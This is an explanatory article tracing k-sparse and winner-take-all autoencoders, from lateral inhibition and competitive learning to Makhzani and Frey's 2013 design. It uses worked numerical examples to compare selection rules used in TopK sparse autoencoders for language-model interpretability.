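# k-Sparse and Winner-Take-All Autoencoders as Precursors of TopK Sparse Autoencoders

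## Autoencoders, sparse codes and ways of selecting active units

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate, hidden layer. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few elements of the hidden layer are active at a time, so the network describes each input with a few learned patterns. Between 2013 and 2015, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey of the University of Toronto built sparse autoencoders that keep the largest activations in the hidden layer and set the rest to zero, and used them to learn features from images. In 2024, the AI company OpenAI applied their 2013 rule to the internal activity of its language model GPT-4 to look for features that people can understand, and other researchers soon modified the rule. The designs differ mostly in which activations they compare with each other, and a table of sixteen numbers is enough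 to show the effects.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) describes a basic network with two parts, an encoder and a linear decoder. The encoder turns the input x, a list of numbers, into the hidden layer z = f(Px + b), where P is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and f is an activation function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each element of the hidden layer is a unit (called a "latent" in the language-model papers), and its value is its activation. The decoder then computes the reconstruction x̂ = Wz + b′. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖², the sum of the squared differences between reconstruction and input, over all the training inputs. The weights are often "tied", meaning that P is set to the transpose of W.

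Each unit corresponds to one column of W. The reconstruction is the sum of these columns, weighted by their units' activations, plus the constant b′. Each column is called an atom, and together the columns are called the dictionary. When the inputs are images, one can display an atom as a picture, such as a pen stroke that many handwritten digits share.

### Overcomplete dictionaries, L0 and L1

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the input has dimensions. Squared error alone is then a poor training objective, because the network can copy its input to its output. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without pressure towards sparsity, the network could memorize its training data and fail to separate out anything meaningful.

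An overcomplete dictionary can also represent the same input in many ways. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length one, the input (3, 4) equals 3 times the first atom plus 4 times the second, which takes two active units. It also equals 5 times the third atom, which takes only one. The number of active units is the L0 of the code. Sparse coding looks for a description with a low L0, and Makhzani and Frey write the problem as minimizing ‖x − Wz‖² while keeping L0 below a limit k.

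Solving that problem takes a lot of computation. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten. The usual methods avoid trying them all, but they still run an iterative search for each input. An autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through the encoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gives this as the reason for using autoencoders on language models, where a separate search for each activation vector would not scale.

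The encoder still has to learn to be sparse, and L0 is hard to train with because neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how the loss changes when a number changes slightly. If an activation moves from 5 to 4.9, the count of active units stays at one, so the gradient of L0 doesn't show which way to change the activation. The common remedy is the L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations to the squared error. In the small example, the L1 penalties of the two descriptions are 7λ and 5λ, so L1 ranks them in the same order as L0.

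But L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose only the third atom is active, with activation z. The squared error is (5 − z)² and the total loss is (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the best activation is 4.5, although the true value is 5. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper on GPT-4, cites it as one reason for dropping the L1 penalty. Doubling the length of an atom and halving its activation also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser, so designers who use L1 usually fix the length of every atom at one. And λ controls L0 only indirectly, so getting, say, 32 active units requires training with several values of λ and checking how many units are active each time. Keeping only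 the largest activations avoids all three problems.

### What a sparse code was for

In 2013 researchers wanted sparse codes mainly as input to a classifier. Labelled images were scarce and unlabelled ones plentiful, so researchers usually trained a feature learner on the unlabelled images, trained a simple classifier on its features for the few labelled ones, and judged the features by the classifier's accuracy. *Sparse Filtering* (Ngiam, Koh and colleagues, 2011) used this procedure on STL-10, which has 100,000 unlabelled images and training sets of only 1,000 labelled ones. A linear classifier reached 31.8% accuracy on raw pixels and 53.5% on the learned sparse features. The same architecture with random, untrained weights reached 50.2%, so learning the features accounted for only about three points of the gain.

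Sparse representations seemed to help classifiers, but the methods that produced them also used particular activation functions, sampling steps and penalties, so it was unclear how much of the benefit came from sparsity itself. Makhzani and Frey designed the k-sparse autoencoder to isolate the effect of sparsity. It keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

Current interest in sparse autoencoders has a different source, the effort to interpret language models. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer represents every token by a long list of activations. The entries in this list, the model's neurons, are hard to interpret one by one because many respond to several concepts that look unrelated. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and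 to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so that each neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Training an overcomplete sparse autoencoder on the model's activations is an attempt to separate these concepts and give each its own unit.

Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and researchers directly challenged it in late 2026. Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons of InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied the problem closely, to architectural flaws and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. A companion paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues,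 2026), reports that neurons in those models are sparse and can be described concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire, and found two unrelated concepts contributed at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name John in two unrelated settings: text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and text about the Gospel writer. The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same moment, so a neuron may still contribute different concepts at different times. Even so, the case for learning a separate dictionary is weaker than it looked in 2024.

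The change of purpose also removed a way to measure success, because interpretability has no measure comparable to a classifier's error rate, which shows whether features are useful for classification. Low reconstruction error at a low L0 is not an adequate substitute. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active unit per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by devoting a unit to every possible input, but would have no interesting structure.

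### Population and lifetime sparsity

Activations can be sparse in two ways. Population sparsity means that each input activates few units, which makes its description short. Lifetime sparsity means that each unit is active on few inputs. This makes the unit informative, because a unit that is active on every input cannot help distinguish one input from another.

A code can have few active units on each input without each unit being active on few inputs, and the reverse is also possible. If a layer has 100 units and is given 100 inputs, and units 1 and 2 are active on every input while the other 98 are active on none, every input has only two active units, but units 1 and 2 are never off. If instead all 100 units are active on inputs 1 and 2 and none are active on the other 98 inputs, each unit is active on only 2% of the inputs, but inputs 1 and 2 activate the entire layer. Both cases average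 two active units per input and two active inputs per unit, and differ only in how the activity is distributed. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a modelling study of the visual cortex, notes that under graded measures the two kinds of sparseness are "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some codes.

Population sparsity leads to lifetime sparsity when activity is spread evenly across features. Ngiam and colleagues call this even spread high dispersal, and require every feature to have roughly the same mean squared activation. If most entries in the table are zero and the zeros fall evenly across the feature columns, every column must contain many of them.

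Methods of the time tended to control either how many units were active for each input or how often each unit was active, but not both. K-means clustering is the extreme case of the first, population sparsity, because it assigns each input to a single cluster. Many sparse autoencoders used a penalty that pushed each unit's average activity towards a target, but Makhzani and Frey objected that this did not guarantee a sparse code for each input. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (Romero, Radeva and Gatta, 2014) enforced both constraints in their strictest form. Its training target made exactly one unit active for each input and every unit active equally often, using a counter that penalised a unit each time the algorithm chose it. This method reached 56.6% accuracy on STL-10, three percentage points above sparse filtering.

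They credit lifetime sparsity with preventing dead outputs, which are units that the network never or almost never selects. Such units stop learning because the error signal passes only through active units. Requiring each unit to be active on few inputs does not prevent this, since a unit that is never active also meets that requirement. The other half of Romero and colleagues' definition does prevent it, by requiring that every unit get an equal share of the activity.

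A unit is called dead if it almost never activates, which Gao and colleagues define as not having been active for 10 million tokens. Ayonrinde's *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a figure of 64.7% dead units for an autoencoder with 34 million units. It also describes how a rarely used unit receives few updates, becomes less useful for reconstruction, and so is used even less.

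### Eight values, three rules

Ayonrinde treats choosing active units as dividing a fixed budget of activations across a table of the inputs in a batch and the units in a layer. Selection rules differ in what they assign quotas to. With four inputs, four units and a budget of eight, for example, at most eight of the 16 activations are kept.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
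| A | 16 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 13 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

One way to use the budget is to keep the top two values in each row, which is the k-sparse rule with k = 2. OpenAI's TopK works the same way. Here the rule keeps units 1 and 2 for every input. Units 3 and 4 go unused, even though unit 3 has a 12 on input A, larger than any value in rows C and D. One batch is not enough to call a unit dead, but if every batch looks like this one, units 3 and 4 will never learn.

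If we instead keep the top two values in each column, every unit is active exactly twice, and unit 4 keeps its modest values of 4 and 5. Makhzani and Frey (2014) used this kind of quota in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, keeping a fixed percentage of each unit's activations across a small batch. However, input B now has four active units, A has three, D has one and C has none. For C, the decoder can output only its constant b′, as it would for any other input with no active units.

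Selection without quotas keeps the eight largest values in the whole table. Inputs A and B get three units each, C gets two and D gets none, while unit 4 again goes unused. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced this rule for language models.

| Rule | Active units on A, B, C, D | Times active, units 1 to 4 | Sum of kept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two per input | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 85 |
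| Top two per unit | 3, 4, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 84 |
| Top eight overall | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 0 | 93 |

The free contest necessarily keeps the largest sum. Whether it also gives the best reconstruction depends on what Ayonrinde calls the monotonic importance heuristic, the assumption that larger activations contribute more to reconstructing the input. All three rules rely on this assumption to some degree, and Ayonrinde lists it as a limitation of the approach. A small activation may carry essential information, and different units may have different natural scales. Unit 4 never exceeds 5 in this table, so its 5 on input D could matter as much as a 16 from unit 1.

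Under both the per-unit rule, which selects within each column, and the whole-table rule, the units an input keeps also depend on the other inputs in the table. If row A is replaced with zeros, C goes from no active units to three under the per-unit rule, and D does the same under the whole-table rule. Keeping the top two units for each input gives the same results for B, C and D as before the replacement.

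One could impose both quotas, two entries per input and two per unit, in the spirit of Romero and colleagues, so that no row or column is empty. But the best selection that satisfies both has a sum of only 71, and it must keep C's 2 and discard one of A's two largest values. The three simpler rules also keep eight entries, but the quota per input leaves some units with none, the quota per unit leaves some inputs with none, and the open contest can do either.

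## Competitive learning and lateral inhibition before 2013

All three selection rules make units compete for a limited number of places. Researchers had studied competition between neurons for decades before anyone built it into an autoencoder. In the early models, units suppressed one another until only the strongest stayed active, without a step that sorted the activations. Physiologists call this suppression within a layer lateral inhibition, and some of the clearest measurements of it come from the eye of the horseshoe crab.

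### From inhibition to a single winner

Each facet of the horseshoe crab's compound eye has a receptor that sends impulses down its own nerve fibre, faster in brighter light. Hartline first assumed that these receptors worked independently, as he recounted in his Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967). Then he noticed that stray light in the laboratory often slowed the receptor he was recording from. The light was falling more directly on neighbouring receptors, which inhibited the one he was recording. With Floyd Ratliff and others, he found that the inhibition was mutual, grew with the number of lit neighbours and the brightness of the light on them, and weakened with distance. It vanished when they cut the fibres connecting the receptors.

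In one recording of 1.5 seconds, receptor 1 fired 53 times when lit alone and receptor 2 fired 46 times. When both were lit, the counts fell to 43 and 35. Hartline and Ratliff found that the loss depended on how fast the other receptor was actually firing, not on how much light it received. Above a threshold t, the relation was close to a straight line:

r₁ = e₁ − K(r₂ − t)

Here e₁ is the firing rate of receptor 1 when lit alone, r₁ and r₂ are the rates when both receptors are lit, and K is the strength of the inhibition. A matching equation holds for receptor 2, and both must hold at once. With more receptors, each equation gets one inhibition term per neighbour. Receptors can therefore affect each other indirectly. For example, lighting a third group of receptors, near enough to inhibit receptor 2 but too far away to affect receptor 1, makes receptor 1 fire faster.

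Mutual inhibition exaggerates differences, because a strongly lit receptor inhibits a weakly lit one more than the weakly lit one inhibits it. In the recording, receptor 2's count fell from 87% to 81% of its neighbour's. Hartline saw this as useful for vision because it accentuates edges and contours.

Stronger inhibition could silence the weaker receptor entirely, rather than just sharpen the contrast. If the threshold is zero and K is the same in both directions, K = 0.25 gives 44 and 35 impulses, close to the recorded counts. With K = 0.9, the equation for receptor 2 gives 46 − 0.9 × 53, which is negative, so receptor 2 stops firing and receptor 1, no longer inhibited, returns to 53. Any K above about 0.87 has this effect. But once K exceeds about 1.15, receptor 2 can also silence receptor 1 if it starts firing first, so the weaker input may win. A network that picks its winner by mutual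 inhibition therefore needs inhibition that is neither too weak nor too strong. In computer simulations it is easier to find the largest activation and set the others to zero, as many later models did.

### Letting only the winner learn

Researchers began developing competitive learning in the 1970s. It adjusts the winning unit's weights so that the unit responds more strongly to similar inputs in future. DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), describes Christoph von der Malsburg's 1973 model of the visual cortex as possibly the first computer simulation to demonstrate self-organization. Von der Malsburg rescaled each unit's weights after every adjustment, so that a unit could strengthen some connections only by weakening others. His model drew partly on earlier work by Stephen Grossberg, who developed much of the theory. In 1976 Grossberg proved that such a system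 settles on a perfectly stable classification if the patterns are sparse enough or there are enough units. Teuvo Kohonen arranged the units in a map and updated the winner's neighbours too, shrinking the neighbourhood during training, so that nearby units came to represent similar inputs. He also remarked that, ideally, every unit in a trained network would win equally often.

David Rumelhart and David Zipser studied a deliberately simple version in 1985. They divided each layer into clusters of units that inhibit one another. In every cluster, the unit with the largest input takes the value 1 and the rest take the value 0. The input is a pattern of active and inactive lines, and each unit has positive weights on these lines that add up to one. Its total input is the sum of its weights on the active lines. Losing units do not change. For the winner, the change in the weight wᵢ on line i is

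Δwᵢ = g(cᵢ/n − wᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if the line is active and 0 if not, n is the number of active lines, and g is the learning rate. Every line gives up a fraction g of its weight, and the active lines share the proceeds equally.

For example, a unit with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four input lines receives an input of 0.6 when lines 1 and 3 are active. A second unit with the same weights in reverse order receives 0.4 and loses. With g = 0.1, the winner's weights first shrink to 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09, which lowers their sum by 0.1. This amount is then split equally between the weights on lines 1 and 3, so the new weights are 0.41, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.09. The same pattern would now produce an input of 0.64. If this were the only pattern presented, the unit's weights would approach 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.

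With varied inputs, the weights settle where gains and losses balance on average. If all patterns have the same number of active lines, each weight is then proportional to the probability that its line is active when the unit wins, so the weights form an average of the patterns that the unit wins. The winner moves a fraction g of the way towards each input it wins, so the units drift towards the centres of groups of similar inputs. This is a form of clustering, closely related to a k-sparse autoencoder with k = 1.

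### What the units learned

Rumelhart and Zipser first tested competitive learning on pairs of dots. They drew the 16 input lines as a 4 × 4 grid, and each pattern activated one of the 24 pairs of adjacent points. A cluster of two units started from random weights, and after 400 presentations each unit responded to one half of the grid. The dividing line was usually vertical or horizontal and occasionally diagonal. The units received the 16 lines in no particular order, so they could pick up the grid's layout only from which lines were active together.

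They could also explain the even split. Their analysis predicts that the system will spend most of its time in states where the sum of B/N over the units is small. Here N is the number of patterns a unit wins, and B is the number of those on its border, meaning that they overlap with a pattern won by another unit. Two units share the same border, so B is the same for both, and the sum is smallest when the border is short and each unit wins half the patterns. The even split comes from the structure of this data, and the learning rule does not guarantee it for other data.

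The patterns in the next experiments were letters drawn in dots on a 7 × 14 grid, with room for two side by side. What a cluster learned depended heavily on its size.

| Patterns | Units | What the units came to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 2 | A from B, in either the first or the second position |
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 4 | The four pairs, one per unit |
| AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC, BD | 2 | The first letter |
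| AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC, BD | 4 | The second letter |
| A, B, S, E | 2 | A and E from B and S, which look alike in this typeface |
| AA, BA, SB, EB | 2 | A and B from S and E in the first position, following the second letter |

In the experiment with eight pairs, two units learned to detect the first letter, while four units trained on the same data learned to detect the second. Users of sparse autoencoders face a similar choice when they set the dictionary size. The last row shows that a second signal can override visual similarity. After training, Rumelhart and Zipser removed the second letter, and the units still grouped A with B and S with E.

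Lines were harder to separate by orientation. On a 6 × 6 grid, which has six horizontal and six vertical lines, each unit in a cluster of two typically captured three of each, so the winning unit did not indicate a line's orientation. This happened because competitive learning groups patterns by overlap. Parallel lines share no points, while every horizontal line crosses every vertical one, so lines of different orientation count as more similar than parallel lines.

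Adding a fixed marker beside each line, one for all horizontals and another for all verticals, did not teach a cluster of two units to distinguish the lines themselves. The units learned the markers and responded at random once these were gone. In a cluster of four, two units divided the vertical lines between them and two divided the horizontal ones, and they kept this division without the markers. Rumelhart and Zipser then fed two such clusters of four into a further cluster of two, whose units learned to tell vertical from horizontal with or without the markers. This system had three layers, though, and the markers had served as a hint about the answer during training.

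### Units that never win

The letter experiments also exposed the problem of dead units. The letters covered only part of the grid, so a unit that started with most of its weight on lines that were never active might never win.

One remedy was leaky learning, in which the losing units also move towards the input, but with a much smaller learning rate, about a tenth of the winner's in these experiments. A unit that never wins slowly drifts towards the data until it wins an input. The other remedy gave each unit an adjustable threshold, which rises when the unit wins and falls when it loses. A unit that keeps losing becomes more sensitive until some pattern activates it.

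DeSieno objected that leaky learning pulls all the units towards the average of the data and so distorts the final regions. It also tends to slow training. His own method, the "conscience", developed the idea of an adjustable threshold. Each unit keeps a running estimate p of how often it is the closest to the input. If there are N units, its fair share is 1/N, and it receives a bias

b = C(1/N − p)

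where C is a constant. The unit that learns is the one with the smallest squared distance to the input after subtracting b. A unit that wins too often has a negative bias, which adds to its distance, while a neglected unit gets an advantage. (DeSieno's joke was that a frequent winner starts to feel guilty.) The estimates count wins in the ordinary competition, without the bias, and the network's output also comes from that competition. The bias affects only which unit learns.

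DeSieno's test used 15 units and inputs between 0 and 1, with most inputs near 0. All the units started at 0.5, and C was 10. A unit with p = 0 therefore had an advantage of 10/15, or about 0.67. Squared distances could not exceed 1, so such a unit could win inputs far from it. With the conscience, the units were winning about equally often after 3,200 presentations. With the ordinary rule and the same learning rate, they still had not spread out properly after 32,000. DeSieno then removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. Under the ordinary rule, only one unit crossed the gap, and it won every input on the far side, where much of the data lay. This did not happen with the conscience. However, the conscience leaves a small permanent bias against units in dense regions, and C determines how nearly equal the win rates become.

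Mozer's *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (1990) pursued the same aim by adding a penalty on unequal win rates to the training objective. The penalty moves a unit towards every input if it wins less than its share, and away if it wins more. Mozer gradually reduced the penalty to zero over roughly the first 5,000 of 125,000 training presentations so that it would not shape the final solution.

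These methods aim to use all units equally, which is a stricter goal than keeping every unit alive. Equal use suits clustering, where each unit represents a portion of the data, but it is less obviously right for features, since some features are rare. The counter that Romero and colleagues used in 2014 is similar to the conscience mechanism, while OpenAI's TopK autoencoder uses an additional loss term to revive dead units without requiring equal use.

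### From one winner to several

A layer with one winner can produce only as many different codes as it has units, so 100 units give 100 codes. Allowing two winners gives 4,950 combinations, and allowing ten gives about 1.7 × 10¹³. A single winner also hides similarity, because two inputs with different winners have codes with nothing in common, however alike the inputs are. With several winners, similar inputs can share some of them.

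Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa (1988), in *On the K-Winners-Take-All Network*, showed how mutual inhibition can select a chosen number, K, of winners. Each of the network's N nodes has an output between −1 and +1, inhibits every other node with equal strength, and receives the same constant external input, 2K − N, which is the sum of the outputs when K nodes are at +1 and the rest are at −1. When too many nodes are on, the sum exceeds 2K − N and the network pushes every node down. It pushes them all up when too few are on.

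They proved that, if the nodes respond steeply enough, the network always settles with exactly K positive nodes, and that these are the K nodes with the highest starting values. The nodes keep their order because the difference between any two of them never changes sign. For example, with K = 2 and starting values of 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, the first and third nodes end up positive and the others negative. The final state identifies the winners but does not preserve their starting values, which a k-sparse autoencoder needs for its reconstruction.

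Other networks of the time had no such guarantee. *Dynamically-Adaptive Winner-Take-All Networks* (Lange, 1991) simulated a common design with a fixed inhibitory weight of −0.2 between every pair of units. Five units with inputs between 0.10 and 0.14 settled on a single winner. When the inputs were between 0.50 and 0.54, the inhibition was too weak and three units stayed on. With 100 units, the inhibition was far too strong and the whole network oscillated.

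Lange replaced the fixed inhibition with a regulatory unit that adjusts itself. At each step, the unit increases the inhibition if the total activation is above the target k and decreases it if the total is below. A second term responds to how quickly the total is changing, which damps oscillations. With the same settings throughout, the network found a single winner within 200 steps for sizes from 2 to 10,000 units. Getting k winners only requires changing the target. A digital computer can get the same result by sorting, so the circuits matter mainly as models of the brain and as designs for hardware.

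When several units win at once, they can be redundant, since two units that have learned nearly the same pattern will both respond strongly to it and take two of the k places. Rumelhart and Zipser had a related problem with separate clusters, because nothing prevented two clusters from dividing the data in the same way. To avoid this, Mozer ran the competitions one after another. The first cluster picks the unit whose weight vector is closest to the input, and the network subtracts that vector from the input. The second cluster does the same with the remainder, and so on. The reconstruction is the sum of the winning vectors.

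His example has four points at the corners of a rectangle, (−1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), and two stages of two units each. The first stage learns the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which separate left from right. Subtracting the winning vector from the input leaves either (0, −0.5) or (0, 0.5), so the left and right sides coincide and the second stage only has to separate top from bottom. Each of the four points therefore gets a different two-bit code.

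Mozer also used the method to compress a greyscale image in patches of 8 × 8 pixels, with up to 80 stages of two units. Each stage adds one bit, so 32 stages describe the 64 pixels at half a bit per pixel. The early stages capture most of the variation, so the code can be cut short without retraining. He compared the method with an autoencoder that Cottrell, Munro and Zipser had trained on the same image, whose continuous hidden activations had to be rounded to a limited set of values afterwards. At 1.25 bits per pixel the signal-to-noise ratios were almost equal, 2.37 for Mozer's method and 2.32 for the autoencoder. At 0.75 bits they were 2.15 and 1.75. Mozer attributed the advantage to learning discrete codes from the start, so the comparison gives little evidence about autoencoders that can keep real-valued activations. He also found, to his "dismay", that engineers already knew the method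 as multistep vector quantization.

Mozer's network chooses its winners one at a time, and each choice depends on what the earlier winners have left unexplained. The later top-k rule chooses all its winners from one set of activations, which is faster, but it has no step that checks whether two winners describe the same part of the input.

Peter Földiák took a different approach to redundancy in 1990 by making the inhibition learnable. The connections from the input followed a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units it links are active together. The connections within the layer followed an anti-Hebbian rule, which increases the inhibition between units that are often active together. In a common form of this rule, the inhibition between units i and j changes in proportion to yᵢyⱼ − p², where yᵢ and yⱼ are the units' activities and p is the target rate of activity for each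 unit. If p is 0.1, two unrelated units that are active at this rate will both be active on 1% of inputs. Inhibition grows between units that are active together more often than that, and weakens between units that are active together less often.

The number of active units can therefore vary from input to input, and units with overlapping roles compete most strongly. Földiák showed on two simple problems that such a network produces a sparse code and reduces the statistical dependence between units while preserving information. He recommended using such codes as input to a later supervised layer, which was also the main use for sparse codes in 2013. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) list several successors that combine Hebbian learning with learned lateral inhibition, including networks of spiking neurons.

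### Competition as the only nonlinear step

These models raise the question of how much a network can compute if competition is all it has besides weighted sums. A single threshold unit, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches some value, cannot compute even the exclusive or of two bits (1 if exactly one of them is 1). But one winner-take-all step can. Let the bits be x and y, and compare three sums:

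| x, y | 2 | 2x + 2y | x + y + 1.5 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | First |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Third |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | Second |

The third sum is the largest exactly when the two bits differ. All the weights are positive, so the competition is the only inhibition needed.

In *Neural Computation with Winner-Take-All as the only Nonlinear Operation* (1999), Maass proved that this works in general. Any network with one hidden layer of threshold units and a threshold output unit can be replaced by sums with positive weights followed by a single k-winners-take-all step. As in the example, the proof constructs one sum for each hidden unit and one reference sum, chosen so that the reference is at least as large as a given sum exactly when the corresponding hidden unit would fire. The rank of the reference then gives the number of hidden units that fire,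 and checking whether the reference is among the k largest replaces the output unit. The replacement can fail for some borderline inputs, which form a set of measure zero, but it can compute every function from bits to a single bit. Maass also proved that a soft version, whose output depends on the rank of an input, can approximate any continuous function with values between 0 and 1 as closely as desired.

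Maass (2000) also proved, in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, that without competition, a feedforward network of threshold units needs at least n(n − 1)/2 + n units to find the largest of n numbers, if n is at least 3. This is 55 units for ten numbers and 500,500 for a thousand. The network needs this many because any two of the numbers might be nearly tied for largest, so each pair requires a unit that receives only those two inputs.

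The encoder of a k-sparse autoencoder also computes weighted sums and selects the largest, and in its simplest form the selection is the only nonlinear step. Maass's theorems therefore suggest that this step is not inherently weak. But the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, possibly for a very large number of sums, and do not establish whether training would find them. Unlike Maass's circuits, the autoencoder must also pass the selected values through a linear decoder.

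Makhzani and Frey cite none of this work in either of their papers, so the documents do not support treating it as the source of the k-sparse autoencoder. The mechanisms are only partly similar. In competitive learning, the winner moves towards the input whether or not another unit already accounts for it, whereas in an autoencoder all the selected units contribute to one reconstruction and each learns from its error.

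## The k-sparse autoencoder of 2013

Makhzani and Frey wanted to know what sparsity achieves by itself, so they built an autoencoder without the special activation functions, sampling steps and penalties of earlier sparse networks. Its hidden units are linear, its loss is the plain squared error, and its codes are sparse only because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. They posted the paper in December 2013 and presented it as a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2014.

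### One training step

The encoder and decoder share a single matrix W, whose columns are the atoms. Training repeats four steps for each input x:

1. Compute all the activations, z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Find the k largest activations and set the others to zero.
3. Compute the reconstruction x̂ = Wz + b′ and the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².
4. Send the error back through the k surviving units only, and adjust the weights and offsets to reduce it.

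The second step thresholds the activations at the k-th largest value, so the threshold changes from input to input while the number of winners stays fixed. A winner could in principle be negative, since the encoder doesn't remove negative values. This hardly matters in practice because the k largest activations are almost always positive for reasonable values of k. Gao and colleagues therefore got indistinguishable training curves when they added a ReLU to their version.

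With the three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the offsets at zero, the input (3, 1) produces activations of 3, 1 and 2.6. If k = 1, only the first atom stays active, and the reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 1. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves this atom towards (0, 1), the part of the input missing from the reconstruction. The atom changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.06), and the error falls to about 0.67. The other two atoms don't change, even though the third had an activation close to the first's.

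Later designs have mostly dropped the shared matrix but kept the rest. For example, the default autoencoder in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps up to 64 positive activations for each input. Its encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, and the two then train separately.

### A linear network for each set of winners

Once the winners are known, the network is linear. Let Γ be the set of winning units, W_Γ the matrix made of their atoms, and b_Γ their offsets. The reconstruction is then

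x̂ = W_Γ(W_Γᵀx + b_Γ) + b′

which only multiplies x by fixed matrices and adds constants. (Strictly, the constants make it affine.) All inputs with the same winners pass through the same linear map, and the map changes only when the winners change. With 1,000 units and k = 25 there are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ possible sets of winners, so the network as a whole can be far from linear.

The case k = 1 is a form of clustering. If the atoms have length one and the offsets are zero, the winning unit's activation wᵀx is the length of x's projection onto its atom w. The reconstruction (wᵀx)w is the closest point to x on the line through w, and the squared error is ‖x‖² − (wᵀx)². So the unit with the largest activation also gives the smallest error, provided no other unit has a negative activation of greater magnitude. Engineers call this scheme gain-shape vector quantization, which *k means for dictionary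 learning* defines as approximating each data point by a multiple of one codeword. It assigns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) to the atom (0.6, 0.8), with multiples of 5 and 0.5, whereas ordinary k-means would treat them as distant points. A faint pen stroke and a bold one can therefore belong to the same cluster.

Overlap between atoms becomes a problem when there is more than one winner. The input (3, 4) produces activations of 3, 4 and 5. The third atom alone reconstructs it perfectly, but with k = 2 the second atom is also selected, and the reconstruction becomes (3, 8), with a squared error of 16. Training works against such overlap, because the error shrinks both winners or turns them away from the direction of the overshoot. Makhzani and Frey also proved that one selection step finds the right set of atoms under conditions that include low overlap between them.

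The encoding step closely resembled existing methods. During the conference's open review, one commenter pointed to marginal regression, a quick approximation to L1-penalized regression. Marginal regression also computes the inner product of the input with every atom and keeps the largest values. In the version the commenter cited, it stops when the sum of the kept values reaches a limit, whereas the k-sparse autoencoder keeps a fixed number of values. An anonymous reviewer called the paper "fairly incremental" for similar reasons but praised the k-sparse method's simplicity.

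### Lowering k during training

Training with a small k from the start can leave many units dead. In the first passes through the data, the network assigns units to groups of training images, much as k-means would, and the remaining units don't get trained.

Makhzani and Frey's remedy was to start with a large k and reduce it. To train an autoencoder with k = 15 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they began with k = 100 and lowered it linearly over the first half of training. In a run of 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, k falls by about 1.7 per epoch until epoch 50 and then stays at 15. With 1,000 units, the average unit is selected for one image in ten at k = 100 and one in 67 at k = 15. Starting with the larger k therefore gives every unit a reasonable chance to learn something before k is reduced.

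The anonymous reviewer found this device "rather hacky" and thought the paper gave the problem too little space. The reviewer expected more dead units as the dictionary became more overcomplete, and asked for experiments with 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 units. The objection was fair, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a dictionary of 1,000 atoms is therefore barely overcomplete. Before this review appeared, Makhzani had told two other commenters that raising k always helped to avoid dead units in the experiments. He had also suggested an alternative, a penalty that encourages each unit to be active on a small share of the training set. Makhzani and Frey went further in their next paper and built the network around a quota for each unit.

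Later experience with the schedule is mostly favourable. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained autoencoders with 8 and 32 times as many units as input dimensions on the activations of a Llama language model. When they held k fixed, some units did not become active until halfway through training. They therefore started with k equal to the number of input dimensions and lowered it to its target over the first 10% of training, which made the units' activity more even. Dead units were so rare that the researchers needed no extra loss term to revive them. But they also initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which other researchers do to prevent dead units, so the schedule may not be the only reason dead units were rare.

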